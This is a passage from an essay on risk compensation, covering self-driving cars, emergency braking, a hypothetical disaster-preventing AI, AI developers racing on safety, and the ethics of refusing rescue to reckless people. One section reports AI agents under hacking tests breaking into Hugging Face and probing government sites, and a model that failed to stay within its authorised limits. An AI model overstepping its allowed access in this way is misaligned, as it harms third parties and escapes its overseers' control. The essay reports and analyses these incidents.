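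Cars pulling in front of the Waymo were typically 6.9 kilometres an hour faster than it was, compared with 3.8 for cut-ins ahead of human drivers. The researchers take this as evidence of exploitation, arguing that drivers expected the Waymo to make room. But a car that pulls in ahead while travelling faster is moving away from the one behind, and in 91.4 per cent of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo, the gap was not closing when the driver entered the lane. Many of these drivers may simply have been overtaking a slower car, in which case a short gap would be less dangerous than it looks.

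The comparison has other weaknesses. Cut-ins ahead of the Waymo happened at higher speeds, though the difference in gaps remained when the researchers compared cases with similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres). The human drivers could be up to 75 metres from the Waymo, where traffic may have been denser or lighter. Waymo's cars also leave more space ahead than most people do. A human driver who follows closely may leave room for only a very tight cut-in, which could help explain why gaps under 5 metres were more common in front of people.

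The figures also conflict. The researchers define the minimum distance as the smallest separation during the manoeuvre, so it can't exceed the gap at the moment of entry. Yet for the Waymo they report a median minimum distance of 12.10 metres, well above the median gap of 7.58 metres. Until someone explains this, the 2-metre difference needs to be treated with caution.

Similarly, in a field experiment by Soni and others, cited by Alhuraish and colleagues, drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they met an automated vehicle. People plausibly give such cars less room. But drivers made fewer of the tightest cut-ins around Waymos, the opposite of what we would expect if they believed that a Waymo could save them from anything.

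### Cars that brake and steer for the driver

A driver who cuts in front of a Waymo relies on someone else's machine for a few seconds. Driver-assistance systems protect the person at the wheel, who decides throughout the journey how closely to watch the road. If he looks away because he expects the car to step in, he risks his own safety.

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Jessica Cicchino (2017) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied it in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates*. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front about 50 per cent less often than the same models without them. With a warning alone, the reduction was 27 per cent. In 2025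 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with the US government, reported reductions of 46 per cent for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for those from 2021 to 2023.

These figures already include any crashes that drivers caused by becoming less careful. Buyers who choose a safety feature may be more cautious than others, which could exaggerate its benefit, but a fall of about half is hard to reconcile with a large offset from less careful driving. This fits Evans's view that drivers respond mainly to protection they can feel. Unlike anti-lock brakes, emergency braking may do nothing noticeable for months. Drivers also gain little by relying on it, since it stops the car abruptly and at the last moment.

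Lane-centring is different because the driver can watch it work all the time. It steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane, usually alongside cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The driver is supposed to stay alert and take over when necessary. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts. After a month with a Volvo that had lane-centring, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The trial was small, but unlike a single simulator session, it followed people as they got used to the system.

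The evidence that these systems prevent crashes is also much weaker. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Highway Loss Data Institute examined crash records for Nissan and BMW cars. They found no convincing evidence that combining lane-centring with cruise control made the cars safer than emergency braking and similar features already did. Driver inattention may have cancelled out a real benefit, or the systems may have had little benefit to begin with. Crash records alone cannot settle which, because they seldom show where the driver was looking or whether the system was on.

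In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was at the wheel to take over if needed, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone. The board criticised Uber for not guarding against people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The car came with its own emergency braking, but Uber had switched this off while its experimental system was driving.

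## What an AI that prevents disasters would change

No AI system yet prevents disasters reliably enough for people to count on it, so nobody can observe how people would respond to one that did. Evidence from other rescuers is useful, but how far it applies depends on how such an AI would differ from them.

### An AI compared with human rescuers

| Feature | Human rescuers | Disaster-preventing AI | Likely effect on risk-taking |
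|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each rescue | High, sometimes including crews' lives | Low | More, because few people would believe a threat to refuse |
| Reach | One place or type of danger | Many dangers at once | More, because care matters in fewer activities |
| Certainty | Limited by weather, distance and staff | Nearly complete | More, until people have no care left to give up |
| Knowledge of who took care | Poor | Good | None, unless careless people lose something |
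| Rules | Partly judgement on the day | Possibly open to inspection | More from people who doubted the rescuer, less from people who overrated it |
| Failures | Mostly separate | Shared by everyone | Probably little |

A mountain rescue team changes how people behave in the mountains, but a climber still has to drive home carefully and lock his front door. An AI that also protected him from car crashes and burglary would give him less practice at looking after himself. Because it covered so many dangers, it could also protect bystanders. If it kept cars from hitting pedestrians, a driver who felt safer and sped up would no longer endanger them.

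The dispatcher in the Grand Canyon case could not tell whether the group needed help because of a broken leg or salty water. An AI with the group's route, water supply and weather forecast might know before they set out that they were carrying too little water. Buchanan's active Samaritan would have liked to make help depend on effort, and this information would make that possible. It would make no difference, though, if careless people still got the same help as everyone else.

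Letting people inspect the AI's rules could lead them to take more risk or less. A skier who knew that the AI would stop him only on slopes with more than a 1 per cent chance of an avalanche could spend his day on slopes just below that limit. If the rules showed instead that the AI did not cover avalanches at all, he would have a reason to avoid those slopes.

A failure that hits everyone at once affects people's behaviour less than it affects what happens to them. Suppose a million people take no care because they trust a rescuer completely, and each has a 20 per cent chance of disaster in a year. If separate human crews fail in one rescue out of a hundred, about 2,000 people a year go without help. If a single AI rescues everyone for 99 years and then fails for a whole year, the average is still 2,000 a year, but all 200,000 people go without help in the same year.

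In the earlier care model, people without a rescuer took enough care to cut their chance of disaster to 1 per cent, or 10,000 disasters a year. The AI's one bad year brings 200,000 losses, twenty times as many, but over the century there are still 800,000 fewer losses than there would be without it. Individuals have little reason to prepare for the bad year, because in that model a 1 per cent chance of failure is too small to make care worthwhile. But hospitals and insurers can cope with 2,000 losses a year far more easily than with 200,000 in one year.

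### A skier, a firm and a state

A man who skis steep backcountry slopes might have an AI that forecasts avalanches, warns him away from the worst slopes and sends machines to dig him out if a forecast is wrong. Untouched snow often lies on dangerous slopes, so, like a racing driver, he has a lot to gain from extra risk. But if the AI prevented 95 per cent of deaths, he would have to take twenty times as much risk to cancel the benefit. He couldn't do that by skiing more often, because twenty times his usual 30 days would be 600 days a winter, but he could choose much more dangerous slopes.

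How much a skier still stands to lose depends on when the AI steps in. If it digs him out after an avalanche, he will have been frightened and may have a broken leg, so he would still want to avoid avalanches. If it always kept him clear of them, he might never feel the danger. An avalanche he sets off could also bury skiers below him. If the system failed once on an ordinary day, a few people might die, and others would hear about it and become more careful.

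A firm that relies on an AI to find and repair flaws in its software gains less from each decision but can calculate the gain more coldly. Suppose the firm pays £1 million a year for security staff, and a serious break-in costs it £10 million and costs the customers whose data is stolen another £30 million. The AI prevents four fifths of break-ins, whether or not the firm employs the staff. The costs below are yearly averages in millions of pounds.

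| | Chance of a break-in | Cost to the firm, including staff | Loss to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, no AI | 5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Staff and AI | 1% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| AI, no staff | 5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 25% | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Before the AI arrives, the firm keeps its staff because dismissing them would cost it £1 million a year. Once it has the AI, dismissing them saves it £0.6 million a year, so it lets them go. The chance of a break-in then returns to 5 per cent, which fully offsets the reduction the AI had brought. The firm ends up £1 million a year better off than before the AI, and its customers gain nothing. Keeping the staff would have saved the customers £1.2 million a year, twice what it would have cost the firm.

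If the AI stops working, the firm is in the last row. Thousands of firms could end up there on the same day if they all use one AI and attackers discover a kind of flaw that it misses. Firms also still suffer some losses while the AI works, since repairing software does not stop an employee from giving his password to a convincing caller. A firm that remembered this might keep some of its staff.

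None of the studies of safety equipment, banks or disaster relief tested anything like this, so the example is a prediction, not a finding about what firms were doing in 2026. Researchers could test it by comparing security budgets and break-ins at firms that adopted such a tool early with those at similar firms that adopted it later.

Even without a rescuer, states have accepted shared dangers to gain an advantage. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper on technology races (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), gives the example of President Eisenhower. He authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, though he knew this made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

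Suppose two rivals have one serious crisis a decade, with a 1 per cent chance that it ends in nuclear war, and an AI that stops escalation cuts that chance to 0.01 per cent. Each government can now press harder for concessions. If this leads to ten crises a decade, the chance of nuclear war in that decade is still a tenth of what it was. But people may die in each crisis before the AI stops it, and neither state necessarily gains anything, because its rival is pressing harder too. If the AI failed without warning and crises continued at the same rate, the chance of nuclear war within a decade would be nearly 10 per cent.

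Unlike most defence pacts, an AI that stopped every escalation, whoever had started it, would protect aggressors as well.

A state that expects an AI to stop an engineered pathogen has less to gain from extra risk. It might save money on vaccine stocks and laboratory inspections, or allow research it would otherwise have banned. But people everywhere would share the danger. Stafford and colleagues note that pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times. If the AI failed to stop such an outbreak, millions might die before a government could restore the precautions it had given up. Even a small increase in risk-taking would therefore matter more here than a large one among skiers.

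### When AI developers are the risk-takers

Research that makes AI systems less likely to do harm protects the companies that build them, and those companies can respond by building more powerful systems. In Trammell's model, this response can make a catastrophe more likely if fear of one had been strongly restraining developers. Trammell suggests that something similar may already have happened on a small scale. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made the chatbots more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

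Trammell's developer has no competitors. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) include competitors in their model, which readers can explore in the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Each company chooses how well its AI performs, and better performance brings more danger. A safety discovery makes every level of performance safer, which would benefit everyone if the companies kept performance the same. But a company that trades some of the added safety for better performance is more likely to beat its rivals. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains that this competition can leave AI systems as risky as they were before the discovery.

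That changes when companies reach a "performance boundary", where making the AI perform any better would cost too much. They can no longer trade safety for performance, so further safety discoveries reduce the danger. A large discovery may therefore help even when a small one would achieve nothing. Companies that care little about safety are already near the boundary, so safety research is most useful to the public when developers are least cautious. In some versions of the model, a safety discovery raises the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions behind this result highly unlikely in practice.

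Some safety research directly addresses the trade-off in this model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends improving the performance of safer designs, such as AI systems that reason in a form people can read, so that developers give up less by choosing them. But developers in intense competition may use such an improvement to make their systems more powerful instead of safer.

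Stafford and colleagues show how suddenly rivals can abandon caution. In their model, two states race to use a new technology. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Both would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. In one example, the states are only mildly hostile and one has a lead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, the race can be stable without either state using it. Below about 17 per cent, both always use it. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make the race as a whole more dangerous, even though each use would be safer.

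In this model, greater hostility never makes disaster less likely, but it makes safety improvements more likely to help. Bitter rivals are already using the most dangerous versions, so they have less caution to give up. A state that is behind but can still win may also take more risks than one that is level with its rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were also more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

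Cheaper computing power can make rivals less safe as well. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their computing power between safety (*X*ₛ) and performance (*X*ₚ). The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

s = A Xₛ^α p^(−θ), where p = B Xₚ^β

Here *p* is performance, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. The other letters are constants. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If *α* and *β* are 0.5 and *θ* is 2, odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 6.4 to 1, so the chance of disaster rises from 10 to nearly 14 per cent. If *θ* is 0.5 instead, the same doubling lowers the chance of disaster from 10 to about 8.5 per cent. Jensen and colleagues find that when identical developers compete, cheaper computing power reduces safety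 whenever *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much of the benefit of better safety research is lost when three competing companies respond by speeding up. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and nobody changed pace, the chance would fall to 63 per cent. But the companies raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tries, this speeding up cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit.

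These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real companies' behaviour. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes.

Faster safety research can also encourage rivals to slow down, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In the paper's model, two firms risk a disaster only when the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research. Suppose that each firm's profits grow by 5 per cent a year if both race, that racing carries a 3 per cent yearly risk of a disaster that ends all profits, and that the firms discount future profits by 10 per cent a year. Racing forever is then worth 12.5 times a firm's current yearly profit.

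If both firms instead keep pace with safety research, they avoid the risk but their profits grow more slowly. Keeping pace is worth 11.1 times current profit if safety research advances at a fifth of racing speed, and 13.3 times if it advances at half that speed. Faster safety research can therefore make keeping pace more profitable than racing for the two firms together. Each firm may still want to race ahead to gain on the other, and Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain stable even when safety research is almost as fast as the race.

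In Gan's model, safety research makes rushing less dangerous, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it raises the speed at which firms can advance without danger. Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful result therefore depends on a safe pace existing and developers being able to recognise it.

### Whether developers hold back

In 2024, critics of applying Trammell's result to AI objected that developers were showing little restraint, so safety work could not reduce it much. They argued that a company already building the most powerful AI it can would not go faster because a new technique made its systems safer. Trammell agreed that developers were showing little restraint at the time, but expected them to show more as AI became more dangerous.

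There were other signs that safety was a low priority. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control future AI systems with superhuman abilities. It also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts thought safety research should have a higher priority.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 weakened the objection. In July, a large group of its AI agents being tested for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

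In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

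OpenAI showed restraint by withholding an AI model it had planned to sell. Its condition for resuming training also means that better safeguards would lead it to do more, which is the response Trammell's model describes. That could still be a good outcome, since safeguards that fixed the problem would make the AI model less dangerous to use.

The evidence covers only one company over a few months. OpenAI acted after its own agents had caused trouble, and it may also have been worried about regulators or its reputation. We also can't tell from the pause how much faster the company would have gone if safety had been no concern, which determines how much risk compensation is possible.

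Other companies expressed support for restraint but did less to practice it. Fudenberg and Koh record that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for slower AI development and leaders of rival companies backed him. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

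### Safety that only postpones failure

Suppose a climber is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it could turn a broken ankle into a death. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures for AI may similarly make an eventual disaster worse. The argument can hold even without risk compensation, because the climber doesn't have to become any bolder for the chalk to make her fall worse.

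The argument has four premises:

- AI will eventually cause a serious failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be at that first failure.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

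Cappelen and colleagues do not object to every precaution. Sterilising a surgical instrument, for example, does not help it become more dangerous later.

Counting only the first failure can make safety measures look harmful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI has a 50 per cent chance of a serious failure each year, and that a failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people, one in the second year 20,000, and so on. The first failure comes after two years on average and kills an average of 20,000 people. If safety measures cut the yearly chance to 10 per cent, the first failure comes after ten years on average and kills an average of 100,000. But if AI development continues after each failure, the expected death toll over the first ten years is 275,000 without the safety measures and 55,000 with them. The early failure is better only if it changes what happens next, for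 instance if people respond by stopping AI development.

Cappelen and colleagues call replies that look beyond the first failure "holism". They consider three versions: that people learn from a serious failure, that AI's benefits outweigh its disasters, and that preventing an early disaster is worthwhile if a final one is coming anyway. They reply to the first that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. That does not follow in the example above, where safety measures help by making failures rarer.

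They consider the second version too speculative, because a powerful AI could cause great harm as easily as great good. They reply to the third that nobody can be sure a final disaster is coming, and that if one is, safety measures might bring it closer. An AI that seems safe may attract more investment, which would speed up the development of a dangerous one. This part of their case does depend on risk compensation by investors.

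Optimists reject the first premise and argue that safety can improve faster than danger grows. If the chance of a serious failure were 10 per cent in the first year and halved every year after that, the chance of ever having one would be about 19 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep improving like this, because it always depends on fallible people, rules and equipment. If the yearly chance could never fall below 1 per cent, a failure within 300 years would be about 95 per cent likely. They also argue that near-perfect safety requires precise control, which destruction does not, and that a brief lapse does more damage when AI is more powerful.

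A third group of critics proposes limiting the damage when AI fails, like putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these measures rely on the same fallible people and equipment, and that no technology can bring back the dead. But they accept that some measures could both prevent failures and reduce their harm. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did.

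An AI that prevents disasters for everyone else would also stop small ones, depriving people of chances to learn what they cannot handle, much as a levee does by holding back small floods. If the AI is likely to fail eventually, some of that experience may be worth having. But people would have to suffer the small disasters to get it, and it would be of no use if the AI never failed.

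## Threatening to withhold help

A rescuer that wants people to stay careful could threaten not to help those who are careless. Such a threat usually fails because, as Buchanan's game showed, the rescuer would still rather help once someone is in trouble. For people to believe the threat, the rescuer has to arrange beforehand that it really will refuse, or that people cannot count on it to come.

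### Rules and reputations

Buchanan wanted helpers to follow an "ethic of personal responsibility". As ProMarket explains, this meant helping only people willing to make an effort, however painful it was to turn others away. He doubted that individuals would manage this, so he also looked to institutions, including constitutional rules that everyone had agreed to. Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, discuss his suggestion that institutions could spare helpers any personal involvement in welfare programmes. This would presumably make it easier to refuse help, since the official deciding would never meet the applicant.

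A rule is most believable when it applies automatically. Some banks borrow through contingent convertible bonds, which typically turn into shares if the bank's capital falls too low. The bondholders then absorb part of the loss without an official having to impose it. White and Walther find that banking regulators with wide discretion cannot carry out the best policy. A regulator who privately knows that a bank is in trouble hesitates to impose losses on its creditors, because this would reveal the bad news and could start a run. Rules that require tough treatment after bad public news avoid this problem, as do contingent convertible bonds.

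Most rules for withholding help have no mechanism to stop whoever wrote them from adding an exception after the first death. They also apply to people the rule-makers didn't have in mind. If a park refused to rescue anyone who entered a closed canyon, it would have to refuse a hiker who went in to help a stranger.

A rescuer without a rule might build a reputation for withholding help by refusing early. But if everyone knows which encounter is the last, the rescuer has no reason to refuse in that one, since there is no later encounter to influence. Refusing in the encounter before it would therefore deter no one, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Koboldt cites two 1982 papers, by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts, that showed how a reputation can still form if people are unsure what kind of player they face.

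In the earlier rescue game, recklessness was no longer worthwhile once people put the chance of refusal above one third. Suppose they think there is a one-in-five chance that a new rescuer is hard-hearted and will refuse every reckless person, and that a soft-hearted one would bluff by refusing half the time. The chance that the rescuer is hard-hearted rises to one in three after they see one refusal, and to one in two after a second. But if the rescuer helps a single reckless person, it drops to zero, because a hard-hearted rescuer never would. People can also draw the wrong lesson from a refusal, as they did from Lehman's failure.

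### Giving the decision to someone else

A soft-hearted rescuer could let someone less sympathetic decide whether to help. Svensson applied this idea to foreign aid in *When is foreign aid policy credible* (1997; journal version 2000). Governments that expect donors to respond to need have little incentive to reduce poverty themselves. Donors could promise more aid to governments that do well, but the promise works only if it binds them. Otherwise donors will go back to giving where need is greatest. Svensson shows that everyone might be better off if donors gave part of the aid budget to an international agency that was less averse to poverty. He also found preliminary statistical support for the underlying problem. In an earlier version, *When Is Foreign Aid Policy Credible?* (1995), he reported some evidence that aid weakens governments' control of their budgets and that budget trouble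 brings in more aid.

In the care model, a rescue costs 50 and prevents 90 of a loss of 100. An agency that gave other people's losses half the weight of its own spending would value the rescue at 45, less than its cost, and refuse. People who knew this would take as much care as they would without a rescuer, and the total expected cost would fall from 6.69 to 4.00. But the agency would also refuse careful people who were unlucky, so nobody would benefit from rescue. A government that appointed such an agency would also be tempted to overrule it as soon as people were in danger.

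Delegating to one strict agency may achieve little if other agencies are more lenient. Svensson points out in *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (2006) that many agencies give aid and often fail to coordinate. A government that one agency turns down can ask another. Competing AI rescuers could weaken one another's threats to withhold help in the same way, especially if customers preferred the most lenient.

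### A limit on capacity

A service with two helicopters cannot send a third, so people readily believe that it will sometimes fail to come. In the care model, suppose 10,000 people each face the danger once and know that the rescuer can carry out only 91 rescues. Their behavior will settle into a pattern in which about 182 of them meet with disaster and half of those are rescued. With unlimited capacity, there would be 1,000 disasters.

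However, a careless person may now take the place of a careful one who needed help just as badly. A rescuer that gives its scarce help to whoever is worst off also still discourages people somewhat from providing for themselves. *Samaritan Agents* (Hagen 2003) examines a donor with a fixed budget and two recipient countries. Suppose the budget is £100 million, each country earns £40 million, and the donor divides the aid so that both end up with £90 million. If one country invests and earns £10 million more, both end up with £95 million. The investing country keeps only half of its extra earnings and the rest in effect goes to its neighbour, so both countries invest less than they would without aid.

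Hagen's model also shows that a hard-hearted agent does not always produce more effort. When aid achieves more in one country than in the other, a donor may do best to appoint an agent who is *more* concerned about poverty than the donor is. Such an agent gives a larger share of the combined resources to the country where aid achieves least. That country therefore keeps more of what it earns and invests more. Its earnings are especially valuable because replacing them would take so much aid. The result is preliminary, and Hagen derived it only for countries where the returns to extra investment fall off fairly quickly.

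A cap on an AI's help would be less believable than a cap on a helicopter crew's. If running another copy of the software costs little, the cap exists only because the owner chose it, and the owner could lift it as soon as somebody was in danger.

### Leaving it to chance

Central banks have often declined to say which banks they would save. They call this constructive ambiguity, and hope that a bank unsure of rescue will hold more capital and cash. A rescuer could go further and decide at random.

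In the care model, if help comes with probability *h*, a disaster costs the person 100 − 90*h* on average. He buys care until his expected loss is 1, so the chance of disaster is 1/(100 − 90*h*). With a rescue cost of 50, the results are:

| Chance of help | Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1% | 4.00 |
| 25% | 2.74 | 1.3% | 3.90 |
| 50% | 2.40 | 1.8% | 3.85 |
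| 75% | 1.87 | 3.1% | 4.03 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 10% | 6.69 |

A coin toss is very nearly the best lottery in this example. It cuts the chance of disaster from 10 to 1.8 per cent and brings the total slightly below what it would be without a rescuer.

To get this gain, the rescuer has to refuse help in 91 of the 182 disasters that occur over 10,000 occasions. Without a rescuer, 100 people would have suffered the full loss, so the lottery leaves almost as many people unaided as having no rescuer would. Each refusal saves 50 but allows 90 of preventable harm.

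The rescuer therefore has a reason to ignore the coin whenever it lands the wrong way, so a lottery requires commitment as much as a flat refusal does. Eijffinger assumes that a lender to troubled banks can commit to rescuing them with some probability, because never rescuing would be too costly to be credible and always rescuing would invite risk-taking. Banks then usually hold more capital and cash than the minimum, but a regulator who worries more about bank failures still rescues more often. In a model by Freixas, the lender rescues only some of the banks that qualify, because rescues are costly, but it does best to save any bank whose failure would do too much damage to society. The lender is thus least able to keep rescue uncertain for the largest banks, whose recklessness could do the most harm.

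With a vague policy, unlike a published lottery, people have to guess their chance of being helped. If the true chance is 50 per cent but people believe it is 90 per cent, they spend only 1.34 on care and the total cost rises to 5.55. If they believe it is 10 per cent, the total cost is 3.78, which is lower than if they knew the true chance. Vagueness therefore works better than a published lottery when people underestimate their chance of help, and worse when they overestimate it.

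### Could an AI commit itself?

A human rescuer cannot show anyone in advance what he will do when a stranger calls for help. An AI's developers could publish its rules and let outsiders test it in thousands of simulated emergencies to see whether it refused when the rules required it to. If it decided by lottery, it could use numbers drawn in public after each call, so that nobody could choose who got help. The developers could also delay any change to the rules by a year, which would be too late to help anyone already in trouble.

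Testing an AI rescuer in simulation might make its threat to refuse help more believable than any promise by a human crew. Outsiders would need to check that the system they had tested was the one answering calls. They would also need evidence that it followed its rules in situations nobody had simulated, which is hard to get for an AI that learned its behaviour from training. If they had both, the AI could no longer build a reputation for refusing by bluffing, because early refusals build that reputation only while people are unsure what kind of rescuer they face.

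Governments and courts can put pressure on the owners of even a perfectly obedient AI. An owner who could override its rules would face the Samaritan's dilemma in the AI's place. If nobody could override the rules, nobody could correct a mistake. For example, if the system wrongly classed everyone in a flooded village as having ignored an evacuation order that had never reached them, a year's delay would be lethal.

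People would also test the rules, some on purpose to learn how much they could get away with, and others by accident because they had never read them. Threatening to refuse help is harmless only if the threat deters everyone, and with enough people it won't.

The public might then turn against the system. The people refused help would be identifiable, and their calls would probably be recorded. In the lottery example, the policy prevents 818 disasters for every 91 refusals, but nobody can identify the people who would have been among the 818. The AI's records might also show that it could easily have saved the caller. People who expect voters or customers to force a change after the first few deaths have less reason to believe the threat.

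### Does recklessness weaken a claim to rescue?

A threat to withhold help may be unjust even if it works. Suppose avalanches bury two men, one who skied onto a slope he knew was deadly and one who was on a public road. The skier might seem to have the weaker claim to rescue.

Luck egalitarians have a reason to think so. According to *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), they believe that justice should remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did nothing to bring about, but can leave inequalities that result from voluntary choices or faulty conduct. Ronald Dworkin called luck that people did nothing to bring about "brute luck" and the results of deliberate gambles "option luck". The man on the road had bad brute luck, and the skier had bad option luck.

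Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, objects that this view abandons the imprudent. She imagines an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. When the ambulance crew learn that he was at fault, they leave him to die by the road. In practice a crew should rescue everyone and sort out fault afterwards, but she thinks this only postpones the problem. A court might find him at fault while he is still on a respirator. On the strictest version of luck egalitarianism, which she attributes to Eric Rakowski, he would then have no claim to further treatment.

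That version would also deny help to people few would call reckless. Firefighters and miners choose dangerous work, so they would have no claim to public help if they were hurt, and neither would a volunteer injured on a mountain rescue.

Anderson accepts that Rakowski's view is unusually harsh. Most luck egalitarians would make people buy insurance, to protect them from their own imprudence. She finds this demeaning, because it treats citizens as too foolish to run their own lives. Christiano (1999) replies that luck egalitarians need not accept her account of their position. They could hold, for instance, that a careless driver deserves to pay for the damage but not to die.

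Her alternative guarantees everyone what they need to live as a free and equal citizen, including medical care, however foolishly they have behaved. A smoker with lung cancer, for example, would get treatment but no compensation for her fear of dying or her months in hospital. Anderson argues that such uncompensated losses give people enough reason to be prudent. This is the residual loss from the care model, where it was only a weak incentive when rescue was very good. Anderson would also allow a tax on especially dangerous activities to cover the extra medical costs, which keeps people careful without abandoning anyone.

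Anderson also rejects letting adults sign away their right to rescue in return for, say, access to a dangerous slope. People may refuse medical care when someone offers it, but she argues that others may not leave a person dying by the road just because he once gave them permission. If she is right, an AI's designers cannot justify a policy of refusing rescue by getting people's consent in advance.

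Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, questions whether the reckless are responsible for their bad luck at all. In his example, a motorcyclist briefly takes off his helmet to feel the wind in his hair, crashes at that moment, and falls into a coma. He needs a very expensive operation that a helmet would have made unnecessary, and he may die if he can't afford it. Fleurbaey accepts that the motorcyclist chose to ride without a helmet, but the motorcyclist did not choose the injury, and death seems out of proportion to what he did.

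Suppose 1,000 motorcyclists take the same short ride without helmets, and one of them needs an operation costing £100,000. They all made the same choice, so holding them responsible for it would mean charging each of them £100. Making the injured man pay the full amount would punish him for being unlucky. Fleurbaey argues that people are not responsible for their luck, because they don't control it and nobody has a taste for bad luck. He concedes that sharing all gains and losses would ruin some activities, such as gambling, but saving a man's life after a crash doesn't take away the pleasure of riding.

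This argument counts heavily against random rescue. The people in the lottery example all take the same amount of care, yet some escape disaster, some get help and some bear the full loss. Those who bear the full loss are unlucky twice, first in the disaster and then in the coin toss. Random rescue does at least spare the rescuer from judging anyone's character, which Anderson considers intrusive and disrespectful.

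Recklessness may still matter in deciding whom to help when a rescuer cannot help everyone. If a helicopter can reach only one of two equally injured climbers, choosing the one who heeded the warnings seems defensible. Letting the reckless one die is much harder to justify when the rescuer could save both with almost no effort or risk, as an AI might.

### Mistakes about fault, and people who had no choice

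An AI might know that a hiker set out with too little water but not why. She may have been showing off, or she may have trusted an outdated map or been unable to afford better equipment. Anderson describes a parent who drops some insurance to pay for food, and considers that choice rational and even morally required. Fleurbaey adds that people may lack information about risks, reason badly about probabilities, or fail to look far enough ahead. A rescuer that refused to help any of these people would be treating poverty and ignorance as recklessness.

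Even a very accurate system would make many such mistakes. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 callers are reckless, and the system correctly identifies 90 per cent of them but wrongly judges 5 per cent of the others to be reckless. It refuses 135 people, and 45 of them, or a third, did nothing reckless. That share grows as the threat deters more recklessness. If only 20 of every 1,000 callers are reckless, the system refuses 67 people, 49 of whom did nothing reckless.

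Children cannot lose their claim to help through a parent's choices. Most luck egalitarians regard a child with poor or careless parents as a victim of brute luck, though on Rakowski's view, as Anderson describes it, children have a claim only on their parents' resources. In the Grand Canyon, a rescuer could hardly have flown out the two teenage sons and left their fathers behind. If a rule guaranteed help to any group with a child in it, some adults might bring a child along to qualify.

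The threat is also limited when the same rescue protects both the person who took the risk and bystanders, because the rescuer cannot punish the risk-taker without abandoning the bystanders too. An AI that stops a speeding car before it hits a pedestrian also saves the driver from the consequences of speeding. If it refused to stop a break-in at a careless firm, the firm's customers would lose their data.

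## Helping on terms that keep people careful

A rescuer can save a speeding driver and still give him a reason to slow down next time, for example by sending him a bill. With remedies like this, the rescuer still helps everyone, but people who choose to be reckless bear some of the cost. These remedies are also easier to believe than a threat to refuse help, because a rescuer would find it much less painful to bill someone who is safe at home than to leave him to die.

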